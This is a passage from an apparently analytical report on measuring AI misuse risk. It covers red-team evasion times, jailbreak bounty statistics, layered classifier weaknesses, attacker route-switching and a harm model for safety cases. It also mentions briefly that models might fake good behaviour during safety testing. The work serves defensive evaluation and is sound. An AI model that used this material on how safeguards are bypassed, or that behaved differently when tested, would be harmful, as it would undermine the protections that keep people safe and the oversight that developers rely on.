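Individual forecasts also differed greatly. Parry and colleagues asked about the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so even the middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range. After 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and their range narrowed considerably. The new evidence may explain the narrowing, but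 people who see one another's answers may also converge without becoming more accurate.

Forecasters who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about what would change it. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, the median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an expert's forecasts are all ten times too high, the ratios between them are still correct. Expert judgement may therefore be more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for showing that the remaining risk is below a threshold.

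### Attackers who choose

Asking experts for the probability that an attacker will make a particular choice can be a mistake, even if the experts are well calibrated. In 2008, the US National Research Council reviewed a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security and objected that it treated attackers' choices as chance events. Unlike a failing pump in a nuclear plant, an attacker looks for the weakest part of the system and may change plans when defenses improve.

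Suppose an attacker can send a harmful request through the developer's own website, where it succeeds with probability 0.5, or through a partner's website, where it succeeds with probability 0.4. Experts look at past attempts and estimate that 70% of attackers use the developer's website. The developer then installs a better classifier there, which cuts the chance of success to 0.05.

| | Before | After |
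|---|---|---|
| Choice as a chance event | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.155 |
| Attacker chooses the better route | max(0.5, 0.4) = 0.5 | max(0.05, 0.4) = 0.4 |

In the first row, the classifier prevents two thirds of successful attacks. In the second, it prevents a fifth, because attackers switch to the partner's website. The 70% accurately described the past, but the classifier changed the conditions that produced it.

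Attack-defense trees handle the attacker's choice of route better than many other methods. Taking the maximum at an OR node means assuming that the attacker picks the best route, so no expert has to guess which route people will prefer. In the model by Copae and colleagues, the attacker also sees the defenses before choosing. Assuming the best route is cautious, since a real attacker may not know which route is best. If an attacker can try both routes, the calculation needs the "at least one" formula, which gives an even higher probability.

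The decision to attack is harder to include. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the number of attackers at each level of AI capability, but their calculation does not link this number to the chance of success. People are more likely to attempt what they expect to work. If AI doubles the chance of success and this attracts twice as many attackers, the number of successful attacks quadruples. Safeguards could also discourage people from trying, and a tree with a fixed number of attackers would leave out this effect.

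In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reviews the long debate over applying risk assessment to terrorism. The recommendations from that debate are to keep models simple, to discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and to consult experts with a representative range of views.

### How errors multiply

A tree combines many leaf values, so modest errors in each can make the result almost useless. Suppose an attack requires four steps, and an expert estimates the probability of each as 0.1, accurate to within a factor of 3. Each true probability could then be anywhere from 0.033 to 0.3.

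| | Each step | All four steps | Expected successes among 1,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values at the low end | 0.033 | 0.0000012 | 0.001 |
| Best guesses | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| All values at the high end | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 8 |

If the estimate for each of the four steps could be off by a factor of 3, their product could be off by up to a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 in either direction. The best guess makes a successful attack by any of these 1,000 people unlikely, but at the high end about eight of them would succeed. With eight steps the factor would be 6,561, so adding detail to a tree makes the answer less certain unless experts know the smaller steps much better than the larger ones.

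The factor of 81 is the worst case, in which all four guesses are wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel. If each guess has a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is a factor of 3^√4 = 9 either way. Righetti's model multiplies several estimates to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, and its range is about this wide. Its central estimate without AI assistance is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning, the estimate would rise to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

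However, a developer can't assume that errors are independent. All four steps may depend on how capable the AI model is or how persistent attackers are, and an expert who misjudges either would then misjudge every step. The factor of 3 may also be optimistic, because the median forecast for novices with language models was wrong by a factor of 5.

The simplest way to make a safety case less vulnerable to these errors is to report the range and base the claim on its unfavorable end. If the developer in the four-step example needs to show that an attack succeeds with probability below 0.05, the rough guesses are enough, because even the high end of the range is 0.0081. They would not support a claim that the probability is below 0.001, although the best guess is ten times lower than that.

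Another is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the leaf values to see which ones matter. In the running example, the probabilities for steps a, b and c are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and the root is 0.01. With illustrative ranges for each step, the results are:

| Value that changes | Its range | Range at the root |
|---|---|---|
| a: keep an account open | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| b: get planning help | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.003 to 0.03 |
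| c: get troubleshooting help | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
| All three | as above | 0.0012 to 0.072 |

The developer should spend the next testing budget on b, which has the largest effect. The claim that the root is below 0.05 still holds if any one value changes, but it fails if all three are at their high ends, so the analyst has to vary them together as well. Sometimes no single value has the largest effect. In the cyber study, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so measuring one of them would not have reduced it much. The analysis also can't show whether an expert's range was too narrow.

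The developer can also avoid probabilities by estimating times or skill ratings instead. Times add up along a route instead of multiplying, so if each time is known to within a factor of 3, the total is too. For example, four steps of 10 days each take 40 days in total, with a range of about 13 to 120 days, regardless of how the errors are related. Similarly, if every skill rating is off by at most one level, the highest rating is also off by at most one level, although a coarse scale may not distinguish a weak filter from a strong one.

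Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities to costs because probabilities are easier to define and combine. An attack's cost includes time, money and knowledge, so an analyst needs some way to convert between them. But they accept that costs may give a simpler picture of what AI adds. They describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who look for bottlenecks, steps that use at least 10% of an attack's resources, and measure how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.

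For the hosted assistant, the developer can time a red team on step b instead of asking an expert to guess how long it takes. Experts still have to judge how many real users would spend that long.

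## Safeguard tests and deployment records as measurements

A developer can measure the leaf values that depend on its own service. In the running example, this includes keeping an account open (step a) and getting each kind of help past the safeguards (steps b and c), but not asking a knowledgeable acquaintance. Even for steps a, b and c, a test measures how particular people do against a particular version of the safeguards, while a safety case needs values for real attackers.

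### Timing a red team

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could measure evasion time, the time a person must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. Specialists first write a set of requests that represents the help an attacker would need. Red-team members then try to get these requests answered, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. Once the score is high enough, the tester moves on to another request. A curve for each tester shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of work.

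Suppose that the set contains only the two requests of the running example, and that five testers spend up to 60 days on them:

| Tester | Days to the first answer | Days to both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | more than 60 |

Nobody can calculate the average time to both answers, because tester 5 never got both. The average for the other four is 22.5 days, which makes the safeguards look weaker than they were. The median for all five is 27 days, however long tester 5 would have needed. But the median doesn't support a claim that attackers need at least 20 days, since two of the five testers were faster. With so few testers, the share of similar people who would need less than 20 days could be from about 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval).

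The developer should read the time for both answers from the curves instead of measuring b and c separately and adding them. Tester 1 needed four days for one answer and only one more day for the other, presumably because the same jailbreak worked again. Adding separate measurements would count the search for that jailbreak twice, which is the same error as counting a shared step in a tree twice.

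If the testers are less skilled or less motivated than real attackers, the measured times will be too long. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the others. The contractors should own no shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. They should also have everything a novice attacker could get, including other AI models, jailbreaks for sale and any public information about the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

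Some of the rules make testers faster than real attackers, which errs on the side of caution. Testers can start with the easiest requests, and they learn the score of each answer they submit. A real attacker needs particular answers and may not know whether they are correct.

The requests are a sample too. If there are many ways to cause a kind of harm, no short list will represent them all, so Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing requests that are unusually easy to get answered. If testers fail even with those, they would probably fail with the rest. It can also be unclear which requests are harmful. Anthropic points out that security professionals do many of the same things as criminals, and that the difference is who does the work and with whose permission. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to block such work until the company had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. The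 later Fable 5.1 blocks mostly the same exchanges, but Anthropic allows it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. An answer that counts as a successful attack in a test of one version may therefore be allowed in the next.

### Testing account bans separately

Testers would spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks if the developer banned them as it bans ordinary users. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the testers' accounts open in the main test, tell them when they would have lost an account, and add the time needed to replace it to their scores. A separate red team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that would be illegal to test.

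For example, suppose a tester gets both answers after 22 days of work and would have lost two accounts to bans. If the other team needs 5 days to replace an account, the evasion time is 22 + 2 × 5 = 32 days. This sum includes only the delay caused by a ban, but the requests that led to the ban may also reveal the jailbreak to the developer, who can then patch it.

Tests also need to account for patching. A tester who finds a jailbreak could use it for every request in one afternoon, whereas a real attacker would need the answers over several weeks and might lose the jailbreak to a patch. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer patches deployed models every 24 hours. During the test, it also patches whenever a tester has had three requests answered, because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer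 can make variations of one that works and give them to different testers, to get more data on how effective patching is.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025), the AI Security Institute's summary of this work, notes that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. The developer can test them separately, but then has to combine the results correctly. The sum above is only right if the separate tests capture everything that happens when the safeguards work together.

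### What red teams have found

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic tested four versions of the classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work for most or all harmful requests in an area. Each tester tried to get answers to eight questions. A method counted as a high-risk flaw if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and as universal if it got all eight.

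| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but testers found only one flaw in it, which is very little data. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but many were probably small variations on others, since the testers made them in about 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute.

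The tester who found the production version's flaw took 30 hours. This understates how long a typical attacker would need, because it leaves out the testers who failed. If the successful tester was just luckier than the rest, 30 hours of work would have had about a 30 / 1,736 = 1.7% chance of finding the flaw. The 30 hours matter more if the finder publishes the jailbreak, because other attackers can then skip the search.

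The newest figures from Anthropic's own bounties concern Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. SC Media reports that a public bounty led to about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the testers found two that worked for specific tasks. Some attackers need only task-specific jailbreaks. The user in the running example needs two kinds of answers and could use a separate jailbreak for each, so the lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence about the values of b and c.

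Anthropic also used an automated attacker to attempt hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns per task. It succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real hacking, and had seen no successful jailbreaks for more complex tasks on the production system.

Outside testers have had more success. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. But vulnerabilities are getting harder to find. The institute's specialists needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. According to the UK government, the time rose from minutes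 to several hours.

These times apply to one kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said that the same model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. So a developer can't use a time from the biology tests in a tree about fraud, and would need more evidence to use a specialist's time for a novice. If specialists need 5 hours, a claim that attackers need 20 days can hold only for much less skilled people, and only until someone shares a working jailbreak.

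### What a clean result rules out

Suppose 300 attempts all fail. If each attempt succeeded with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the probability of success is below 1%. In general, after n independent failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that fewer than one in a million attempts succeed, testers would need about three million attempts, all of them failures.

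The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), for example, the nonprofit FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same collection. FAR.AI tried these attacks on leading models in June and July 2026, using harmful requests in five areas, from chemical weapons to hacking. An attack counted as universal if it worked for at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

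| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

With Grok 4.5, an attack chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely to be universal as a random one, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it was about 26 times as likely. If the red team had tried only random attacks, the 6.3% would have measured those attacks correctly but would have been a very poor estimate of what a skilled person could do.

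For the two models that resisted everything, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% for random attacks. But an attacker needs only one universal combination, and the collection allows more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could be universal without contradicting the result.

The bound is also too low if the attempts resemble each other. In an extreme case, if 300 failed attempts were 30 copies each of ten ideas, the developer would have only ten independent failures, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1%. Timm and colleagues correct for similarity among the attacks that work. For instance, two equally successful attacks that share half of their techniques count as 1.33 attacks instead of two. But this correction doesn't apply when no attack works, so it can't show whether the failures were 1,500 different tests.

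Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because searching for them is expensive. Leaving them out can change the result a great deal. Their tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's automated attacker, which could take up to 400 turns, succeeded in 56.6% of its attempts against the same model. The two tests used different tasks, so the kind of attacker may explain only part of the difference. Still, a developer who had seen only the result from Timm and colleagues would have had no reason to expect such a high success rate.

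Something similar happened when Anthropic used two classifiers in sequence. Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

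### Errors in grading and in prices

A count of successful attacks also depends on who or what judges them. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgement on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked for 90% of requests would score only about 0.9 × 0.764 = 69% and fail the 75% test. The rate probably varies between attacks, because the grader identified hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the weaker models.

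Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the ranking of the models. But the 23.6% comes entirely from Grok and Gemini responses. People checked 200 responses from Claude and GPT models and found no successful jailbreaks, so the check couldn't measure the grader's miss rate for those models, where it matters most because their results are clean.

They also convert their results into dollars, which could be leaf values in a tree of costs. The price depends heavily on what the attacker does. For hacking requests to Grok 4.5, the same experiment gives three figures, the lowest of which appears in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

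| What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|
| Average spending per universal jailbreak found | $24 |
| Finding and confirming one, after a quick check of each attack | $206 |
| Finding and confirming one, with a full test of each attack | $954 |

A real attacker might pay less than any of these prices, because someone who wants only two answers doesn't need to confirm that a jailbreak works for 75% of all requests. But the prices are based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

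Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to calculate that, if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it with their method would cost at least $14,200 on average over many searches, with 95% confidence. This minimum is within the $30,000 budget of the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe. An attacker who spends only a tenth of the average cost has about a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak.

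Repeated attempts are hard to price as well. An analyst might assume that each try has the same chance of success, as in the earlier calculation where 20 tries at 0.1 gave 0.88. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, provide data against which to check this. They sent 100 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak and counted how many requests worked at least once. For GPT-3.5, an old model, the results were:

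| Tries per request | Requests that worked at least once | Expected if all tries were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 46 |
| 15 | 56 | 84 |
| 36 | 63 | 99 |
| 80 | 67 | 100 |

The last column applies the chance per try that fits the first row, 11.6%, to the other rows. The actual numbers rise much more slowly, probably because some requests work easily and others almost never do. The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who simply repeats a request, though it could understate the danger from one who learns from each failure. A developer should measure a leaf over as many tries as a real attacker would make.

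### Safeguards that fail together

Developers combine safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose that a harmful request has to get past three layers, each of which misses 10% of such requests. How many get past all three depends on whether the layers miss the same ones:

| How the misses are related | Requests that get past all three |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% |
| A tenth of each layer's misses have one shared cause | about 1.07% |
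| All misses have one shared cause | 10% |

In the middle row, the shared cause lets 1% of requests past all three layers at once. Each layer misses another 9% of requests, which is 9.1% of the 99% that the shared cause doesn't affect. The share of requests that get past all three layers is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce this to 1.01%, so the developer would do better to find and fix the shared cause.

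*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same argument about techniques for keeping AI systems themselves from causing harm. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, they would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques theoretically and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared. They did not study misuse safeguards, for which a developer can directly measure how much their failures overlap.

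The simplest way to check whether layers fail independently is to run every attempt against each layer separately and record which ones it misses. If two classifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 attempts and their misses are independent, about 10 attempts should get past both. If 40 do, the share is 4%, and a tree that multiplied 0.1 by 0.1 would understate it by a factor of four.

Cunningham and colleagues compared three classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Two were separate language models, and the third was a probe, a much simpler calculation that uses the guarded model's internal activity. The two language models' scores were more similar to each other than the probe's scores were to the larger model's. Combining the probe with the larger model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, although the probe takes almost no computation to run. This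 suggests that adding a different kind of safeguard can help more than adding another of the same kind, even when the different one needs much less computation.

Two classifiers can give similar scores overall and still miss different attacks, so the correlation between their scores is only a rough guide to whether they miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the same data they used to measure its success, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. But equal weights did almost as well for the best combination.

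How the developer connects the layers matters as much as how their errors are related. In Anthropic's production version, the probe looks at every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second classifier, which therefore never checks the attacks that the probe misses. Suppose each stage misses 10% of the attacks that reach it. If both checked every request and either could block it, 1% of attacks would get through. If the second checks only what the first passes on, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A tree that shows the two classifiers as two barriers the attacker has to get past would badly underestimate how many attacks get through such a system.

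Anthropic reduces this problem by making the first stage very sensitive. If the probe missed only 1% of attacks, the two stages together would miss 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9%, close to the 10% that the second classifier would miss alone. The first stage is meant to save computing, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the production version uses about a fortieth as much as running the single large classifier on everything.

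Luo and Han tested combinations more broadly, with 15 defenses and 19 attacks. The defenses screened requests, changed them before they reached the model, or screened the answers. No defense was best against every attack, but some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. These results support using several layers and testing them together. However, Luo and Han compared the defenses using five representative single-message attacks, and defenses that do well together against those may share a weakness that other attacks would expose.

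Safeguards of very different kinds may share fewer weaknesses. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring and access control from measures that change the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier might also defeat refusal training, but it won't help anyone pass an identity check. Multiplying the probabilities for steps a and b is therefore more reasonable than multiplying those for two classifiers, though an attacker with more time and money will probably do better at both steps.

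### Bounties and production traffic

A limited number of people test a model before release, and far more may attack it afterward. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue its work during deployment, with a standing bounty for jailbreaks. Each leaf of the tree then has a series of dated measurements instead of a single value. If the time for step b falls from 20 days to 2 after someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer has to update the tree.

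Market prices could provide another measurement. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. If a jailbreak is on sale for $500, getting one costs at most $500, whatever the red team's curves show. A lack of bounty reports is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody has found a jailbreak or that the people who have can earn more by selling it elsewhere.

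The developer and the person who reports a jailbreak may also disagree about whether it works. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have one shortly after the model's launch, and Anthropic's reply that it wasn't a real jailbreak. If the developer decides such cases after seeing them, its bounty record may make the safeguards look stronger than they are. A grading rule set in advance, like the one in the eight-question tests, reduces this risk.

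Production traffic provides much more data, but most of it is unlabeled. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the production version of its classifiers on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they flagged 0.05% of it for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues use this figure to show that the classifiers rarely interfere with ordinary users. The figure doesn't measure how many of the flags were correct or how much misuse the classifiers missed.

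To estimate the misses, staff could read a random sample of the exchanges that the system let through. If they read 300 and find no misuse, they can conclude only that misuse makes up less than about 1% of those exchanges, by the rule of three. That could still be up to 100,000 in ten million. Staff could instead sample from the 5.5% of traffic that the probe passed to the second classifier, where misuse is probably more common. They would find some of the second classifier's misses, but none of the probe's.

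### What bans and misuse reports leave out

A developer's records of banned accounts contain only the misuse that it noticed, and some kinds are easier to notice than others. Suppose that 100 people misuse the assistant through its own website and 200 through a partner's website, where monitoring is weaker:

| Route | People who misuse it | Share detected | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | 100 | 80% | 80 |
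| Partner's website | 200 | 5% | 10 |

Twice as many attackers use the partner's website as the developer's, but judging by bans alone, they seem to prefer the developer's by eight to one. An analyst who inferred attackers' preferences from these records would put the next safeguard in the wrong place. Trends in bans can also mislead, because a doubling could mean twice as much misuse or twice as much detection.

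Ban records also give a biased value for step a. Suppose the developer bans 60 of 100 misusers after an average of 4 days and never notices the other 40. Its records show an average of 4 days until a ban, but they leave out the 40 misusers who kept their accounts. This makes keeping an account open look harder than it is, and the system look safer. The developer could correct for this by having a red team misuse ordinary accounts without telling the staff who review them, because it would then know how many cases there were to find.

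Published reports of misuse are more useful for checking whether a tree has missed a route, because one confirmed case proves that a route exists, even if it doesn't show how often people use it. Timm and colleagues cite reports of lone attackers who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Their sources include press coverage, a lawsuit, a university study of the group Boko Haram, and Anthropic's 2025 report on a cyber espionage campaign. Only the last is a developer's own account of misuse, which suggests that developers should look beyond their own records when they draw a tree.

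The absence of a report is much weaker evidence. The people a developer catches may be less careful than those it misses, so routes that require more skill are less likely to appear in its reports.

Records can also show how attackers respond to a new safeguard, if the developer looks at more than one route. Suppose the developer installs a better classifier on its own website, and harmful requests there fall from 1,000 a month to 300. If harmful requests through the partner rise from 200 to 700 in the same period, the total has fallen by only 200. The developer would need the partner's records to see this, and both companies would have to detect harmful requests as reliably after the change as before.

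Users who leave for another company's model are harder to follow. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that attackers refused by one model will try several others, and the differences in jailbreak cost give them a reason to. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of about $58, against at least $14,200 for the two most resistant models. A developer that sees a user stop after two refusals can't tell whether the user gave up or went elsewhere. If it counts every such user as deterred, it will overestimate how much harm its safeguards prevent.

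## How a tree would fit into a misuse safety case

A red team's evasion times show how much work the safeguards add for an attacker, but a misuse safety case has to show how much harm the safeguards prevent. The harm prevented also depends on how long attackers are willing to work and what they could achieve without the AI model. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues connected these quantities in an example safety case for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. Their example contains no attack-defense tree, but a tree could supply some of its numbers and make one of its weaker claims easier to check.

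### The claims and their evidence

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold. The threshold is a number, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. The claims that support it, with the main evidence for each, are:

- The assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway. Evidence: experts' assessment of dangerous-capability evaluations.
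- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
  - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. Evidence: written policies.
  - The tests and calculations do not underestimate the risk over the coming month. Evidence: red-team tests, tests of account bans and expert assessment.
  - The resulting estimate is below the threshold. Evidence: the calculation itself.
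- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available. Evidence: the developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the means to remove them.

Most of the detail is in the claim about tests and calculations. The developer has to show, for instance, that the red team's requests represent what attackers would ask and that the calculation of harm is cautious. Expert assessment is the only evidence Clymer and colleagues list for either.

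The developer also has to show that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues relied partly on a judgement that the language models of the time could not fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to make that judgement again for each new model. An attack-defense tree can't support that judgement, because it covers what people do and not how the model responds to being tested.

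### From evasion time to harm

Uplift is the harm expected with the AI model available minus the harm expected without it. To calculate it, the developer first needs the expected harm per year in each situation:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker puts t days into it, and f(t) describes how common that amount of time is among attackers. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. If every attacker puts in 60 days, this average is p(60).

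The developer needs three versions of p: one for a world without the assistant (p_none), one for an assistant without safeguards (p_pre) and one for an assistant with safeguards (p_post). The uplift from the guarded assistant is

U = R_post − R_none

The published equation for R_none contains p_pre, but based on the surrounding definitions, this should be p_none. With p_pre, the uplift would be negative whenever the safeguards delayed attackers at all, however dangerous the assistant was.

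Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none, and they use capability evaluations to estimate p_pre. The red team's results then turn p_pre into p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days of ordinary work to make r requests. The safeguards add E(r), the evasion time for those requests. So an attacker who spends 40 days working and 20 days getting past safeguards has the same chance of success as one who spends 40 days with an unguarded assistant.

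Suppose that there are ten attempts a year, that a successful one does 1,000 units of damage, and that every attacker spends 60 days:

| | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3% | 10 × 1,000 × 0.03 = 300 | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6% | 10 × 1,000 × 0.06 = 600 | 300 |
| Assistant with safeguards, 20 days of evasion | 4%, the unguarded value for 40 days | 10 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 400 | 100 |

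The safeguards cut the uplift from 300 to 100. If the threshold is 150, the developer could release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model. They accept that some are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. That looks difficult for the assumption that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant. An attacker who can't get planning help from the assistant may ask an acquaintance instead and use the assistant only for troubleshooting. This attacker loses less time than the model predicts, so the model understates the risk. An attack-defense tree can represent the choice between these sources of help with an OR node.

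### Where the 20 days could come from

In the running example, the safeguards force the user to keep an account open and find two jailbreaks, which adds 5 + 18 + 6 = 29 days. This total excludes the four days of writing requests, because the user would spend them even without safeguards and r/Q already includes them. If the user could buy a planning jailbreak in 9 days instead of finding one, the tree would gain an OR node and its minimum time would fall to 5 + min(18, 9) + 6 = 20 days.

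The developer could use this value as E(r) in the harm calculation, but a route missing from the tree could make the estimated uplift too low. Suppose each day with the unguarded assistant adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, which fits the 4% at 40 days and the 6% at 60. If the tree left out the purchase, the developer would assume 29 days of evasion and 31 days of work. The estimated chance of success would then be 3.1%, and the estimated uplift would be 10 instead of 100.

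However, a single least time can't replace E(r), which is a random variable because some attackers are much faster than others. Suppose there are two ways past the safeguards. Half the attackers are good at the first and half at the second, and each way takes 10 days for people who are good at it and 30 for everyone else. Each way takes 20 days on average, so a tree with average leaf values has a least time of 20 days. But each attacker will choose the way they are good at and need only 10 days. The chance of success is then 5%, and the uplift is 200, which is over the threshold.

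Even a correct average can give the wrong uplift. Suppose that half of the attackers already have a jailbreak and need no time, while the other half need 40 days, so the average is again 20 days. The first half succeed with probability 6%. For the second half, the equation gives the 20-day value of 2%, but they would presumably ignore the assistant, since they could then reach 3%. The average chance of success is therefore 4.5%, and the uplift is 150 instead of 100.

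The developer could give every leaf the lowest value that any attacker might achieve. This is cautious, but in the last example the lowest time would be zero, so the safeguards would get no credit. A better method is to calculate the tree many times, as Murray and colleagues do with their risk models. Each simulated attacker gets a full set of leaf values from one tester's results and takes whichever route is fastest with those values. Keeping each tester's values together matters because someone who finds one jailbreak quickly will probably find the next one quickly too.

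The result is a distribution of evasion times, although it would be very rough with five testers. The developer would also have to repeat the calculation for different numbers of requests, since a tree has one goal and the harm model needs E(r) for every r.

### Responding within a month

A new jailbreak can invalidate a risk estimate made before release, so the developer in the example follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and it keeps testing the safeguards after release. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, then within one month it improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

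Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, attempts start at random times, and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless at a chosen moment. An attacker partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. With their example values, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who needs one month to act would have two months to notice the problem.

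Other values can give a much shorter time. In the example with 60-day attempts, suppose that attackers spend a third of their time on evasion until a jailbreak appears. An attacker who is 45 days in at that point has done 30 days of useful work. The remaining 15 days are all useful, so the total is 45 useful days and the chance of success is 4.5%. Attempts that end 15 days after the jailbreak therefore already produce uplift at a yearly rate of 150, and a month would be too long. A developer who repeats the simulation should also correct the published pseudo-code, which counts progress from before the jailbreak twice and would give this attacker a 7.5% chance of success.

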